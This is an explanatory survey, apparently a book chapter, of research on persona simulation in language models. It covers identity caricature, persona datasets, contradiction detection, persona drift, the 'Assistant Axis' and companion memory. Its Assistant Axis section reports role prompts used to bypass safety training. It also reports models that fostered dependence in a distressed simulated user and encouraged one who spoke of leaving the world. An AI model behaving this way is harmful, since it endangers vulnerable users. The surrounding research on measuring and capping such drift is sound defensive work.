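Replacing a speaker vector with a phrase like "a blind person" loses the link between a text and its author. The vector comes from what a person wrote, while the phrase gets its meaning partly from what other people have written about blind people, since writers seldom state their own identity. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make this argument in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* and test it with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others imitated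 a group they didn't belong to. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

When asked what life is like for a group, models answering as a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who mention that someone is White are usually outsiders. The pattern didn't hold for every identity, and it disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

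### "Heritage", "resilience" and "abuela"

More recent tests have found caricature in how models describe themselves in character. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their values and their average day, then had three models answer as people with matching demographics. The models relied on words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother), while participants of every race mostly used words like "work", "people" and "time". The models' answers were also more cheerful. On one automatic measure of positive feeling, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

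The comparison is a little unfair, because the prompts gave the models a race and nobody had asked the participants to write about theirs. But race still dominated when the prompt also gave an occupation, nationality and relationship status.

A consistency test wouldn't catch this. A character who brings up her abuela in every conversation agrees with her persona each time.

The wording of a persona prompt strongly affects the result. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models. When the prompt asked for "a Hispanic woman" or "a Hispanic man" in the third person, one version of the OLMo 2 model produced self-descriptions classed as non-English 98.8% of the time, although the prompt was in English. When the prompt used a surname such as Garcia instead, the figure was 0%. Names and an interview format also reduced stereotyped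 words in all five models. But names can also produce the wrong persona, as when Jeanbaptiste, a surname common among Black Americans, produced a history enthusiast from Paris. The larger models did no better, and the smallest OLMo gave some of the best results.

Even a persona free of stereotypes doesn't give a model new knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared models' accuracy on questions about the Igbo of Nigeria with and without ten personas. One small Llama model improved with every persona, by about 10 points on average, and improved most as a professor. A model with Africa-specific training lost five or six points with every persona. If any persona has much the same effect on a model, the prompt has probably changed how the model approaches the test rather than what it knows about the Igbo.

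### Speaking like a local

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared three small models with recorded interviews of people who grew up speaking the dialect. The prompt gave each model a race, a gender and a city, and asked for a life story in a natural, conversational style. The table shows how often two features of the dialect appeared per 10,000 sentences:

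| | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |

Two of the models used "ain't", a word outsiders would think of, more often than people did, and used double negatives far less often. GPT-4o mini nearly avoided both, but the first prompt hadn't named the dialect. When a second prompt asked for tweets in the dialect, Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as people on Twitter did. The life stories that Dunlap and McCoy read were full of absent fathers, gangs and escape through basketball, though some also described pride in Black history and mentoring younger people.

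Copying the dialect perfectly might not be the right goal either. The native linguists consulted for *DialectLLM* (2026), a system for generating conversations in different kinds of English, judged that as many as 90% of the features in a standard database of dialects are ones models should not reproduce. A chatbot should still understand these features when a user writes them.

A foreign persona can change the content of advice as well as its style. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about personal problems. The models answered each question both in another language and in English "as a native speaker" of that language. One question was about a boyfriend who always says "I didn't mean to" when he gets feedback. When answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback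 was meant to help the relationship, but when answering in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

Across twelve languages, the personas used more friendly and positive words but paid less attention to the other person's feelings and recommended confrontation more often. Won and Hu didn't ask real speakers, so we can't tell which version is closer to the advice Koreans give. Both could be accurate only if Koreans are blunter when they write in English.

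*Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (Xu and Abdullah, 2026) changed only the nationality and language in twelve English profiles of people with depression. One small model correctly identified the more depressed of two patients 98% of the time in English but 63% in Bengali. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%, so the small model's weakness as a judge, rather than the translated patients, may explain much of its drop.

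### Three words for "you"

Role is easier to test in a language whose grammar depends on it. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, strangers and people in authority, *tumi* for peers, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) described everyday situations in Bangladesh to twelve models and asked them to choose the right form. Accuracy on these questions and others about titles and family terms ranged from 46% for a small Llama model to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

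Most models were too formal far more often than too familiar, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one or the setting was casual. A companion playing an older sister sounds like a stranger if it calls its user *apni*. Sijan and colleagues suspect that the models learned mostly from formal text.

Native speakers accepted two forms in 157 of the 590 situations that tested "you". Even in those situations, five of the six models whose probabilities Sijan and colleagues could examine typically gave almost all the probability to one form. Li and colleagues' network had similarly settled on a single answer in 2016.

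Choosing the right form depends on knowing who has power over whom, and models are worse at judging this than at naming a relationship. For *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had native speakers label scenes from French and Egyptian films. On the French scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people about the type of relationship was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and people's agreement with one another was 0.78. On differences in power, the model's agreement with people was 0.32, and people's agreement with one another was 0.57. People find power hard to judge too, but the gap between the model and people is much wider for power than for relationship type.

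### Instructions and examples

*PersonaFactory* (2026) tries to prevent caricature through its instructions for writing characters, which warn against using details as shorthand for a nationality and note that someone from a coastal city can be an accountant. The warning may make biographies more believable, but it can't supply Bangla pronouns or Igbo customs that a model hasn't learned.

Another way is to show the model how a particular person talks. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) gave models the first five turns of a real dialogue and had them take over from one of the speakers. The models adapted to that speaker's style, though they sometimes overdid it. Like a speaker vector, this method takes identity from a person's own words, and it needs only a few of them. It is not yet clear whether the style would last in an open-ended conversation with no real speaker to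 imitate. Five turns may also reveal nothing about where the speaker lives or how she treats her friends.

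## The shortage of conversations that reveal a speaker's identity

A model can learn to talk like someone from their conversations only if the conversations show who that person is, and most don't. "See you at eight" could come from almost anyone. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, call ordinary conversation persona-sparse for this reason. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, cite research in which around 80% of Twitter posts were about the author's feelings, thoughts or activities. Yet a post like "so tired today" is about its author without revealing her age or where she lives.

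This shortage matters because a model trained with a profile attached to every reply learns to ignore the profile if it is irrelevant to most of them. People paid to have conversations in which they describe themselves do so far more than people normally would.

### 1,155 invented people

Zhang and colleagues built the best-known collection of staged conversations, PERSONA-CHAT. Online workers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each, such as "I have four children" and "I recently got a cat". Other workers then received random profiles and got to know each other in character, which produced 10,907 conversations. In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so the team told them to ask questions as well. Even so, in one published conversation, a worker playing an artist with four children uses six messages to mention the children, *Game of Thrones* and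 painting, all from the profile.

The team also had every profile reworded to stop models from succeeding just by matching words. For example, "My father worked for Ford" might become "My dad worked in the car industry". One test was to pick the real next reply out of 20. A simple word-matching program was right 21% of the time without a profile, 41% with the original profile and 21% with the reworded one, so its whole gain came from shared words. A neural network scored 32% without a profile, 51% with the original and 35% with the reworded one, so it kept a little of its gain.

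When people chatted with the strongest models, a profile raised the average consistency rating from 3.36 to 3.44 out of 5, while the engagement rating fell from 3.88 to 3.50. With about 100 conversations per model, the gain in consistency could easily be chance. People could tell the chatbot's profile from a random one 81% of the time. Engagement may have fallen because a chatbot with a profile concentrates on talking about itself. Zhang and colleagues found that replies from the chatbot without a profile reflected more of the human's interests.

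Zheng and colleagues complain that models trained on such data pick up the habit of displaying the profile in every reply.

### 5.44 million conversations from Weibo

Their own data came from the Chinese social network Weibo, where nobody had asked people to describe themselves. They took 5.44 million short exchanges from PersonalDialog, a collection that also gives each speaker's gender, location and interests. A script with hand-written rules, such as matching words, labelled about 0.88 million of the exchanges (16%) as persona-related. The true share could be higher or lower, because such rules miss hints and count coincidental matches.

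Zheng and colleagues wanted to use all the exchanges without teaching the model to ignore profiles. They first trained a network on Chinese novels so that it could write fluently. They then fine-tuned it on the Weibo data, adding embeddings for each speaker's gender, location and interests to the words of the conversation.

To write a reply, the network uses attention, a calculation that takes a weighted average of the parts of a text and gives most weight to those most relevant to the next word. It does this separately for the profile of the person replying ($O_T$), the conversation ($O_C$) and the words of the reply so far ($O_{prev}$). It then merges the three results:

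$$O_{merge} = \alpha O_T + (1-\alpha)O_C + O_C + O_{prev}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the profile's weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the sum is $0.1\,O_T + 1.9\,O_C + O_{prev}$, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it is $0.9\,O_T + 1.1\,O_C + O_{prev}$. The conversation's weight never falls below 1. The three weights always add up to 3, so the profile's share is about 3% in the first case and 30% in the second.

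Suppose a positive value at one position in these lists of numbers makes the network more likely to use the word "Nanjing". In this invented example, the profile contributes 2.0, the conversation −0.5 and the reply so far 0.3. The merged value is −0.45 when $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 1.55 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, so only the second setting makes the network more likely to mention the city.

A small additional network, trained on the script's labels, estimates from the conversation how likely the reply is to be persona-related, and this probability is used as $\alpha$. During training, the corrections that reach the main network through $O_T$ are also multiplied by $\alpha$, so the many replies unrelated to persona do little to train it to ignore the profile. After training, a developer can let the small network set $\alpha$ or set it by hand.

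Zheng and colleagues tested the model on 10,000 random exchanges and on 521 persona-dense ones, where the conversation invites people to say who they are. Human judges rated samples of the replies from 0 to 2:

| | Fits the profile (random) | Fits the profile (dense) | Fits the conversation (random) | Fits the conversation (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.46 |
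| $\alpha$ estimated | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| Real replies | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 1.81 |

On the random exchanges, the model with $\alpha = 1$ scored higher for persona than the real replies. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a strength, but it looks more like the old problem of models mentioning their profile when nobody asked. On the dense exchanges, where people talk about themselves, every version of the model scored well below the real replies.

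An automatic classifier classified 92% of the model's replies to the dense exchanges as showing the profile, against 62% for the best rival. Human judges gave the same two models almost the same ratings, 1.198 and 1.195. I would trust the judges, because the classifier was right only about three-quarters of the time in its own test.

The competing models did produce some worse replies. One of them, fine-tuned only on the persona-related exchanges, answered a message about weekend plans with "Are you in Nanjing or Nanjing?"

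### A stay-at-home mother without children

A chatbot can mention its profile constantly and still contradict it. Ordinary conversation also offers few examples of such contradictions for a chatbot to learn from, because people seldom say they have a dog and then deny it, so researchers have had to create them.

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built the Dialogue NLI dataset from PERSONA-CHAT. Workers reduced each profile sentence to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program attached the triples to matching messages. Sentences with the same triple count as agreeing. To get contradictions, the team paired sentences whose triples conflict, such as liking and disliking cooking. They also changed numbers, so that three sisters became four. The dataset has about 310,000 training pairs, each labelled as agreeing, neutral or contradictory.

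A program trained on these pairs can check a chatbot's candidate replies against its profile. Welleck and colleagues lower the score $s_i$ of any reply that seems to contradict it:

$$s_i^{\text{new}} = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the program's confidence that there is a contradiction, $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the first and $k$-th candidates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the top reply scores 0.9, the tenth scores 0.5, and $\lambda$ and $c_i$ are both 1, the top reply drops to 0.5, level with the tenth. In tests about possessions and family, where a third of the candidates were deliberately contradictory, the share of contradictory first choices fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

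The method compares two sentences at a time and covers only the kinds of fact in PERSONA-CHAT. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) introduced DECODE, a collection for which people continued 17,713 conversations so that the last message contradicted an earlier one. They also collected real contradictions by chatbots, including one that called itself a stay-at-home mom and then said it had no kids yet. A detector trained on DECODE correctly judged 85% of a balanced set of human–chatbot conversations, compared with 75% for one trained on Dialogue NLI.

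Using the detector to choose among a chatbot's possible replies reduced contradictions only modestly, because the detector let through the ones it was bad at catching. Contradictions fell from 29.0% to 1.1% by the detector's count, but only from 31.8% to 25.6% by human count.

Part of the problem is that people and models contradict themselves differently. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, gathered about 10,500 contradictions from eight models. One model wrote that it had been to a travel destination before, then that it had never been to the country. For seven of the eight models, at least 8% of the sampled contradictory replies also contradicted themselves within a single message, while none of 200 human-written examples from DECODE did.

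Large models have since become much better at spotting contradictions. In *VISTA* (2025), GPT-5 scored 89.1 out of 100 and a small Llama model scored 67.0 on a measure that combines how many contradictions a model finds with how many of its flags are correct.

### From hiking to a love of nature

A five-sentence profile leaves most of a person's life unspecified. People easily fill in the gaps, guessing that someone who likes hiking probably enjoys nature. In *Like hiking?*, Majumder, Jhamtani and colleagues (2020) gave a chatbot 45 such guesses for each profile sentence. The guesses came from COMET, a model trained on a collection of everyday causes and effects, and covered, for example, what the person probably wants, needs or feels.

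Adding all the guesses to the profile hardly helped, lowering perplexity (where lower is better) from 21.5 to 21.1. It fell to 16.2 when the chatbot had to choose one profile sentence or guess for each reply. When a user mentioned a new interest in religion, a chatbot whose profile said "I'm a Hindu" replied that it went to temple regularly. Judges found the chatbot's replies more engaging than the real ones in 62% of comparisons and less engaging in 31%, but they more often found the real ones relevant.

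Going to temple is a reasonable guess, but many Hindus don't go regularly. A chatbot that fills out its profile this way will tend to resemble the typical member of each group, which is how the caricatures in the previous section arise. The guesses can also contradict the profile. *Improving Personality Consistency in Conversation by Persona Extending* (2022) checks for these contradictions with the same kind of inference as Dialogue NLI.

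### Leaving the profile out

Majumder and colleagues also included an empty sentence among the choices, for replies that need nothing from the profile. *WHAT, WHEN, and HOW to Ground* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2023), from the Korean company SK Telecom, describes a chatbot that remembers facts about its user and must also learn when not to use them. The researchers limited their training conversations to two personalised replies per session of 10 to 12 turns. For many of the other replies, they gave the model only irrelevant facts about the user, with an ordinary reply as the correct answer, so that it learned to ignore such facts.

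Adding more such examples made the model more fluent but less likely to use the user's personal details. Even in the final system, 22 of 160 personalised replies didn't make sense, compared with 11 of 383 other replies. In one conversation, the chatbot had been given the details that the user taught at an art academy and was busy at weekends. When she said she was getting ready for her cousin's wedding, it asked if she was going to the academy that day.

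Large language models have the same weakness. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1, on messages unrelated to the chatbot's profile. The more of the profile the models received, the more of it they worked into their replies. Shin and colleagues suspect that training to satisfy every instruction leads models to treat a profile as a list of things to say.

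Common measures of persona consistency give higher scores to replies that mention irrelevant profile details. One measure, which relies on Dialogue NLI, gave an average of 0.11 to replies written without a profile and 0.92 to replies written with all of it, although none of the profile was relevant. A developer who picks the model with the best consistency score may therefore be picking one that keeps bringing up its profile when it isn't relevant.

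Shin and colleagues reduce this overuse by adjusting the model's activations. They record the activations once with the full profile and once with only the relevant sentences, then average the difference over many conversations. Subtracting this average while the model writes its reply makes it less likely to use the whole profile. For a Llama model on PERSONA-CHAT, their overuse score fell from 0.92 to 0.74. The score is rough, though, since it averaged about 0.6 across the four models even when they had no profile.

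### Conversations written by language models

Developers can now have language models write the missing conversations. This is cheap, involves no real users and lets the developer decide who is speaking. In *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a program draws an age, job, city, problem and mood at random, and a model rejects implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a pension. The model then writes a description of the character and plays it in conversation with a second model, which acts as a listener or adviser. Luo and Laban generated 45,000 conversations this way, using 4,500 characters.

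When two models talk to each other, one can slip into the other's role. For example, a model playing a client with a problem may start giving advice. When each model received the conversation in the standard format, human judges found this in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Luo and Laban relabelled every message as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to speak, and the judges then found no cases. Luo and Laban also measured less persona drift.

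When GPT-4o mini played both parts, ten conversations by the same character were nearly identical in meaning, with an average distance of 0.09, compared with 0.50 between different characters. Luo and Laban treat this stability as a sign of a coherent persona, but it doesn't show that the persona is realistic. A real person who asked for advice ten times would probably vary more.

Adding detail to a character doesn't necessarily add variety. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, examined requests that models had written on behalf of invented people. Compression software, which removes repetition, shrank these requests by a factor of 2.8 to 3.2, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 for human-written ones. When models did creative writing in character, a long description of a PR manager produced answers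 hardly more varied than the bare label "PR manager" did. The larger of the two main models matched or beat human writers on several measures of varied wording, so sameness isn't inevitable, but these were single answers rather than conversations.

Invented people can also be biased in one direction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million American personas and had models answer questions as them. Personas made only from census data came closest to real election results. The more of a persona a model had written, the further left the persona's votes moved, until in one simulation of the 2024 election the Democrats won every state. These personas also preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*, and longer persona descriptions were more positive.

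Models also write too cheerfully when they imitate real people. *Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) had four models write the next comment in discussions between Wikipedia editors in five languages. In every language, the models wrote too few negative comments and too many suggestions. Giving them 5 to 20 of the editor's earlier comments worked better than giving them a written profile, just as a few turns of real dialogue had helped models adapt to a speaker's style.

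Wikipedia editors' arguments about sources differ from conversations between friends, but a companion trained on synthetic conversations could easily inherit the agreeableness of that data. Synthetic data could produce the too-perfect personality that XiaoIce's designers worried about, even if no one intended it.

### Intimate chats as training data

Conversation records from companion apps would solve much of the shortage. People tell a companion about their divorce, their job and their mother's illness, so these conversations naturally reveal a lot about the user. They are also the conversations people would least want a stranger to read. In a sample from SK Telecom's constructed dataset, a user complains about housework and mentions having nobody to help, and "I live alone" goes into her profile. The same entry about a real user would be useful to a friend, but it could also expose her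 to burglary.

Researchers have avoided the privacy problem to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues told their workers not to use personal information. Zheng and colleagues used the posts and profiles of 1.31 million Weibo users and don't discuss consent in their paper on the model. XiaoIce drew most of its replies from its own past conversations, which shows that a company can reuse private chats without training a new model.

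Removing names offers limited protection, because what people say often identifies them. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a simple word-matching program could identify a speaker's profile among about a hundred others with 94% accuracy, and accuracy improved as the conversation went on. Those speakers had been assigned facts to mention, but someone confiding in a companion chatbot for a year would reveal far more.

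Fucci and colleagues replaced usernames with codes and rewrote the editors' profiles in neutral words. They also measured whether models reproduce the behaviour of a whole group, because a faithful imitation of one person raises the risk of impersonation without consent. But their most successful method was to show a model one real person's past comments. Developers who want a lifelike persona therefore have a reason to use such comments, even though they are the material that most needs permission.

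Ticking a box at sign-up is weak consent for this. Users can't know then what they will confide two years later, and the people they talk about, such as a former husband, never agreed. Users who have come to depend on the companion may also accept new terms they dislike, because refusing would mean losing it.

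## Tests of whether language models keep a character and a shared past

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year will notice whether its character has changed and whether it remembers her sister's name. The developer supplies the character, but the shared past has to come from records of the user's own conversations. A chatbot can be good at keeping one and bad at keeping the other, and researchers mostly test them separately.

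### Four ways to give a model a character

The easiest way to give a language model a character is to describe the character in the system prompt. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the software has to resend the prompt and the conversation so far for each new reply.

In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, told its user that it couldn't message them on Discord, the chat service they were both using at that moment, and spoke of Paul as somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the fault to a program that sent the persona only on the first turn of a session. On later turns the model received a general prompt for Claude along with a long history in which it had been Paul.

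He then reproduced the fault on purpose. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the software sent the persona on every turn, but 37 of 40 did when it sent the persona only once. A single automated check-in message was enough to cause the fault. However, when a proper conversation with a person came just before the persona disappeared, the model carried on as Paul in all 20 sessions. The conversation history can evidently keep a model in character for a while.

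The change was also easy to miss. In ten sessions where the user didn't call Paul by name, the replies looked normal, but when asked directly, the model identified itself as Claude every time. These results come from one model with one persona, so the exact rates may not apply to other products, but other users of the same software reported the same fault three months later.

A developer can set facts about a character in a prompt and change them in a minute, but the rest of the character's life remains unspecified.

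Fine-tuning on examples of the character talking builds the persona into the model's weights, so it no longer depends on a prompt. This works best for manner of speaking. Rinna, for example, learned a tone of voice more easily than consistent likes and dislikes. Changing a fact, such as moving Mina from Busan to Seoul, may require retraining.

Reinforcement learning can train a model to stay consistent across whole conversations. A program scores how consistent the model was in each conversation, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. However, Shin and colleagues found that common consistency scores favour replies that mention irrelevant parts of the profile, so a model trained on such a score would probably learn to mention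 them too.

The fourth method changes the model's activations while it generates text. A developer can adjust the strength of the change without retraining, but needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't normally give to customers of their best models. The method works better for broad qualities, such as playfulness, than for particular facts about the character, such as having a sister.

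### Asking the same question twice

To measure drift, Luo and Laban question a character about its worries, feelings and motives before a conversation, then ask the same questions again later. An embedding program turns each answer into a list of numbers, and drift is

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big)$$

where $A_0$ is the first answer, $A_t$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ is the embedding. The cosine shows how closely two lists point in the same direction. To get it, we multiply the matching numbers, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths.

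This invented example uses embeddings of two numbers, though real ones have hundreds or thousands. Before the conversation, Mina says she is worried about her exams, and the embedding is (3, 4). Ten turns later she says her exams are stressing her out, and the embedding is (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96 and the drift is 0.04. If she instead says she is here to help with whatever is worrying the user, and the embedding is (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.60 and the drift is 0.40.

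Luo and Laban used this measure to test their "self" and "partner" labels. With GPT-4o mini, the labels lowered drift by 0.024 for worries and 0.042 for feelings. The improvement for feelings was three-quarters of a standard deviation, so it was fairly consistent, but it is unclear whether a user would notice it. With DeepSeek, the labels made no reliable difference to answers about motives.

The formula counts every change as drift, even appropriate ones, such as a character describing her feelings differently after being comforted. It can also miss a direct contradiction. "I have a sister" and "I don't have a sister" are about the same thing and use nearly the same words, so their embeddings may be close.

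The questions can also be a problem, because asking them in the middle of a conversation changes it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *CONTEXTECHO* by copying the conversation at a given point, asking the question in the copy and then discarding the copy. Direct questions may be too easy as well. Leins and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models described their persona correctly when asked, but showed less and less of it in free conversation.

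### Drift after eight rounds, and in 2026

In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. The result is still cited, but it came from LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, as Ko and Geiping (2026) note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Developers would not build a new companion on that model today.

Kenneth Li's group suggested attention decay as the explanation. A model writing a reply divides its attention among all the text it has received, and the persona prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 300-word prompt would get half of it after 300 words of conversation and about 3% after 10,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, but the prompt's share still tends to shrink. To counter this, the group guaranteed the prompt a minimum share.

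Newer models still drift. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four AI judges rated 18 symptoms in the student's latest messages, for a total between 0 and 54. Some conversations included reminders, either at fixed times or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting point:

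| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two general sentences, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the specific lapse, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, most of the student's symptoms had disappeared by the end. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Waiting for the character to drift before giving a reminder had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule, perhaps because the character has already slipped by then. It also led to more reminders.

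Another model wrote the specific instructions, which were two to four sentences on what to correct, based on how each symptom's rating had changed. Those ratings also made up the final score, so the instructions were partly tailored to the test. To use this method, a companion chatbot's developer would first have to decide which behaviours to rate.

The effect of the general reminders wore off quickly, which isn't surprising because the software deleted each one after a single reply. When reminders came at fixed times, scores held roughly steady over the stretches that included one and fell by about five points over the others. A companion chatbot could receive a reminder before every reply, but Leins and colleagues didn't test this.

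Ding and colleagues found a different pattern when they studied the ordinary assistant persona in 57 real sessions, mostly of programmers working with AI. Asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model would reply that it had no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python and explain why. The team tested one of the sessions on 23 models. On a three-point scale of assistant-like behaviour, 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless text of equal length.

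This drift was already present at the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. It persisted when the software replaced the earlier conversation with a summary to save space. Nearly all the models returned almost completely to the assistant's manner after a short exchange in which they were told that they were AIs without preferences. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

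These sizes are uncertain. Across all the sessions, AI judges from different companies disagreed even about whether the average model had become less assistant-like, though they agreed on which models drifted more.

A conversation partner can also change a model's usual style. Ko and Geiping had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Models that debated copies of themselves each ended up with a recognisable style, while models in mixed pairs moved towards each other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku influenced its partners more than they influenced it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A companion might similarly come to sound like its user, although debates between models can't establish that.

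### The Assistant Axis

None of these experiments involved the conversations people have with companion chatbots. Lu and colleagues came closer in January 2026, using three open models: Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. They first needed a way to measure from a model's activations how far it had moved from its default character.

For each of the 275 roles, the researchers gave a model five versions of a prompt and 240 questions, producing 1,200 answers per role. They kept the answers in which an AI judge found the model really playing the role, and averaged the model's activations across them. They did the same for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average minus the average of all the roles, and a reply's position on it shows how Assistant-like the model is in that reply.

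To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it. When asked to play an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

The researchers then generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

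The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The model's position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just said. Confessions of vulnerability and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away from its persona, and practical questions brought it back. This fits poorly with the idea that a persona wears off as a conversation gets longer, and better with the early drift in the programming sessions. It is a problem for companion chatbots, because people use them largely to confide.

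Across many roles, models further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Being far from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself, though. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far away, but only the demon was especially willing to help with harmful requests.

Lu and colleagues limited the movement with a method they call activation capping:

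$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer of the network, $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the position is 7, then $7 - 5 = 2$, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and moves the position up to 5. The part of the activations perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

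They set the limit near the Assistant's usual position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to prompts that used a role to bypass the models' safety training fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't drop overall.

In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever", and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, Llama encouraged a user who spoke of leaving the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

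These are single conversations between simulated users and models well behind today's best, and the models had no companion persona to keep. But in these cases the model invited dependence after it had lost its usual character, which complicates the fear that a consistent character makes users dependent. A companion assigned the persona of a devoted lover could still make the same promise while staying in character.

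### What a companion can remember

Even a chatbot with a stable character can't ask how a user's job interview went unless the software has saved something about it. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT may save memories at any turn of a conversation and Claude at the end of a session. The simplest design puts the whole list of saved memories into the prompt of every new session.

Lists get long, so developers have tried other designs. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares about ten of them. Some systems keep a running summary and rewrite it when it gets too long, which loses detail each time. Some keep the old messages and retrieve the ones most similar to what the user has just said. Others fill in a profile, with slots for the user's job and city. When the user moves, the new city replaces the old one, so the companion can no longer say where she used to live. Zhu and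 Wu's own system keeps a timeline of events, a map of how people and events are connected, and a set of lasting facts with their sources.

ZifaMem is a memory system made for companions. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that it summarises each session and keeps the summary as a lasting memory if the session was important or had an emotional peak. It decides which memories to retrieve with the score

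$$0.35 \times \text{similarity} + 0.30 \times \text{strength} + 0.35 \times \text{importance}$$

where strength depends on things like a memory's age and how often the system has used it. Suppose a user asks what to do on Sunday, and the system has two memories. Her love of hiking has a similarity of 0.8, a strength of 0.5 and an importance of 0.3, so it scores 0.535. Her mother's funeral has values of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and scores 0.66. With these invented figures the funeral comes first, although the question is about a day out.

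A companion chatbot doesn't have to mention every memory it retrieves. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) treats whether, when and how to use the past as separate design decisions, because its participants described both welcome and unwanted reminders.

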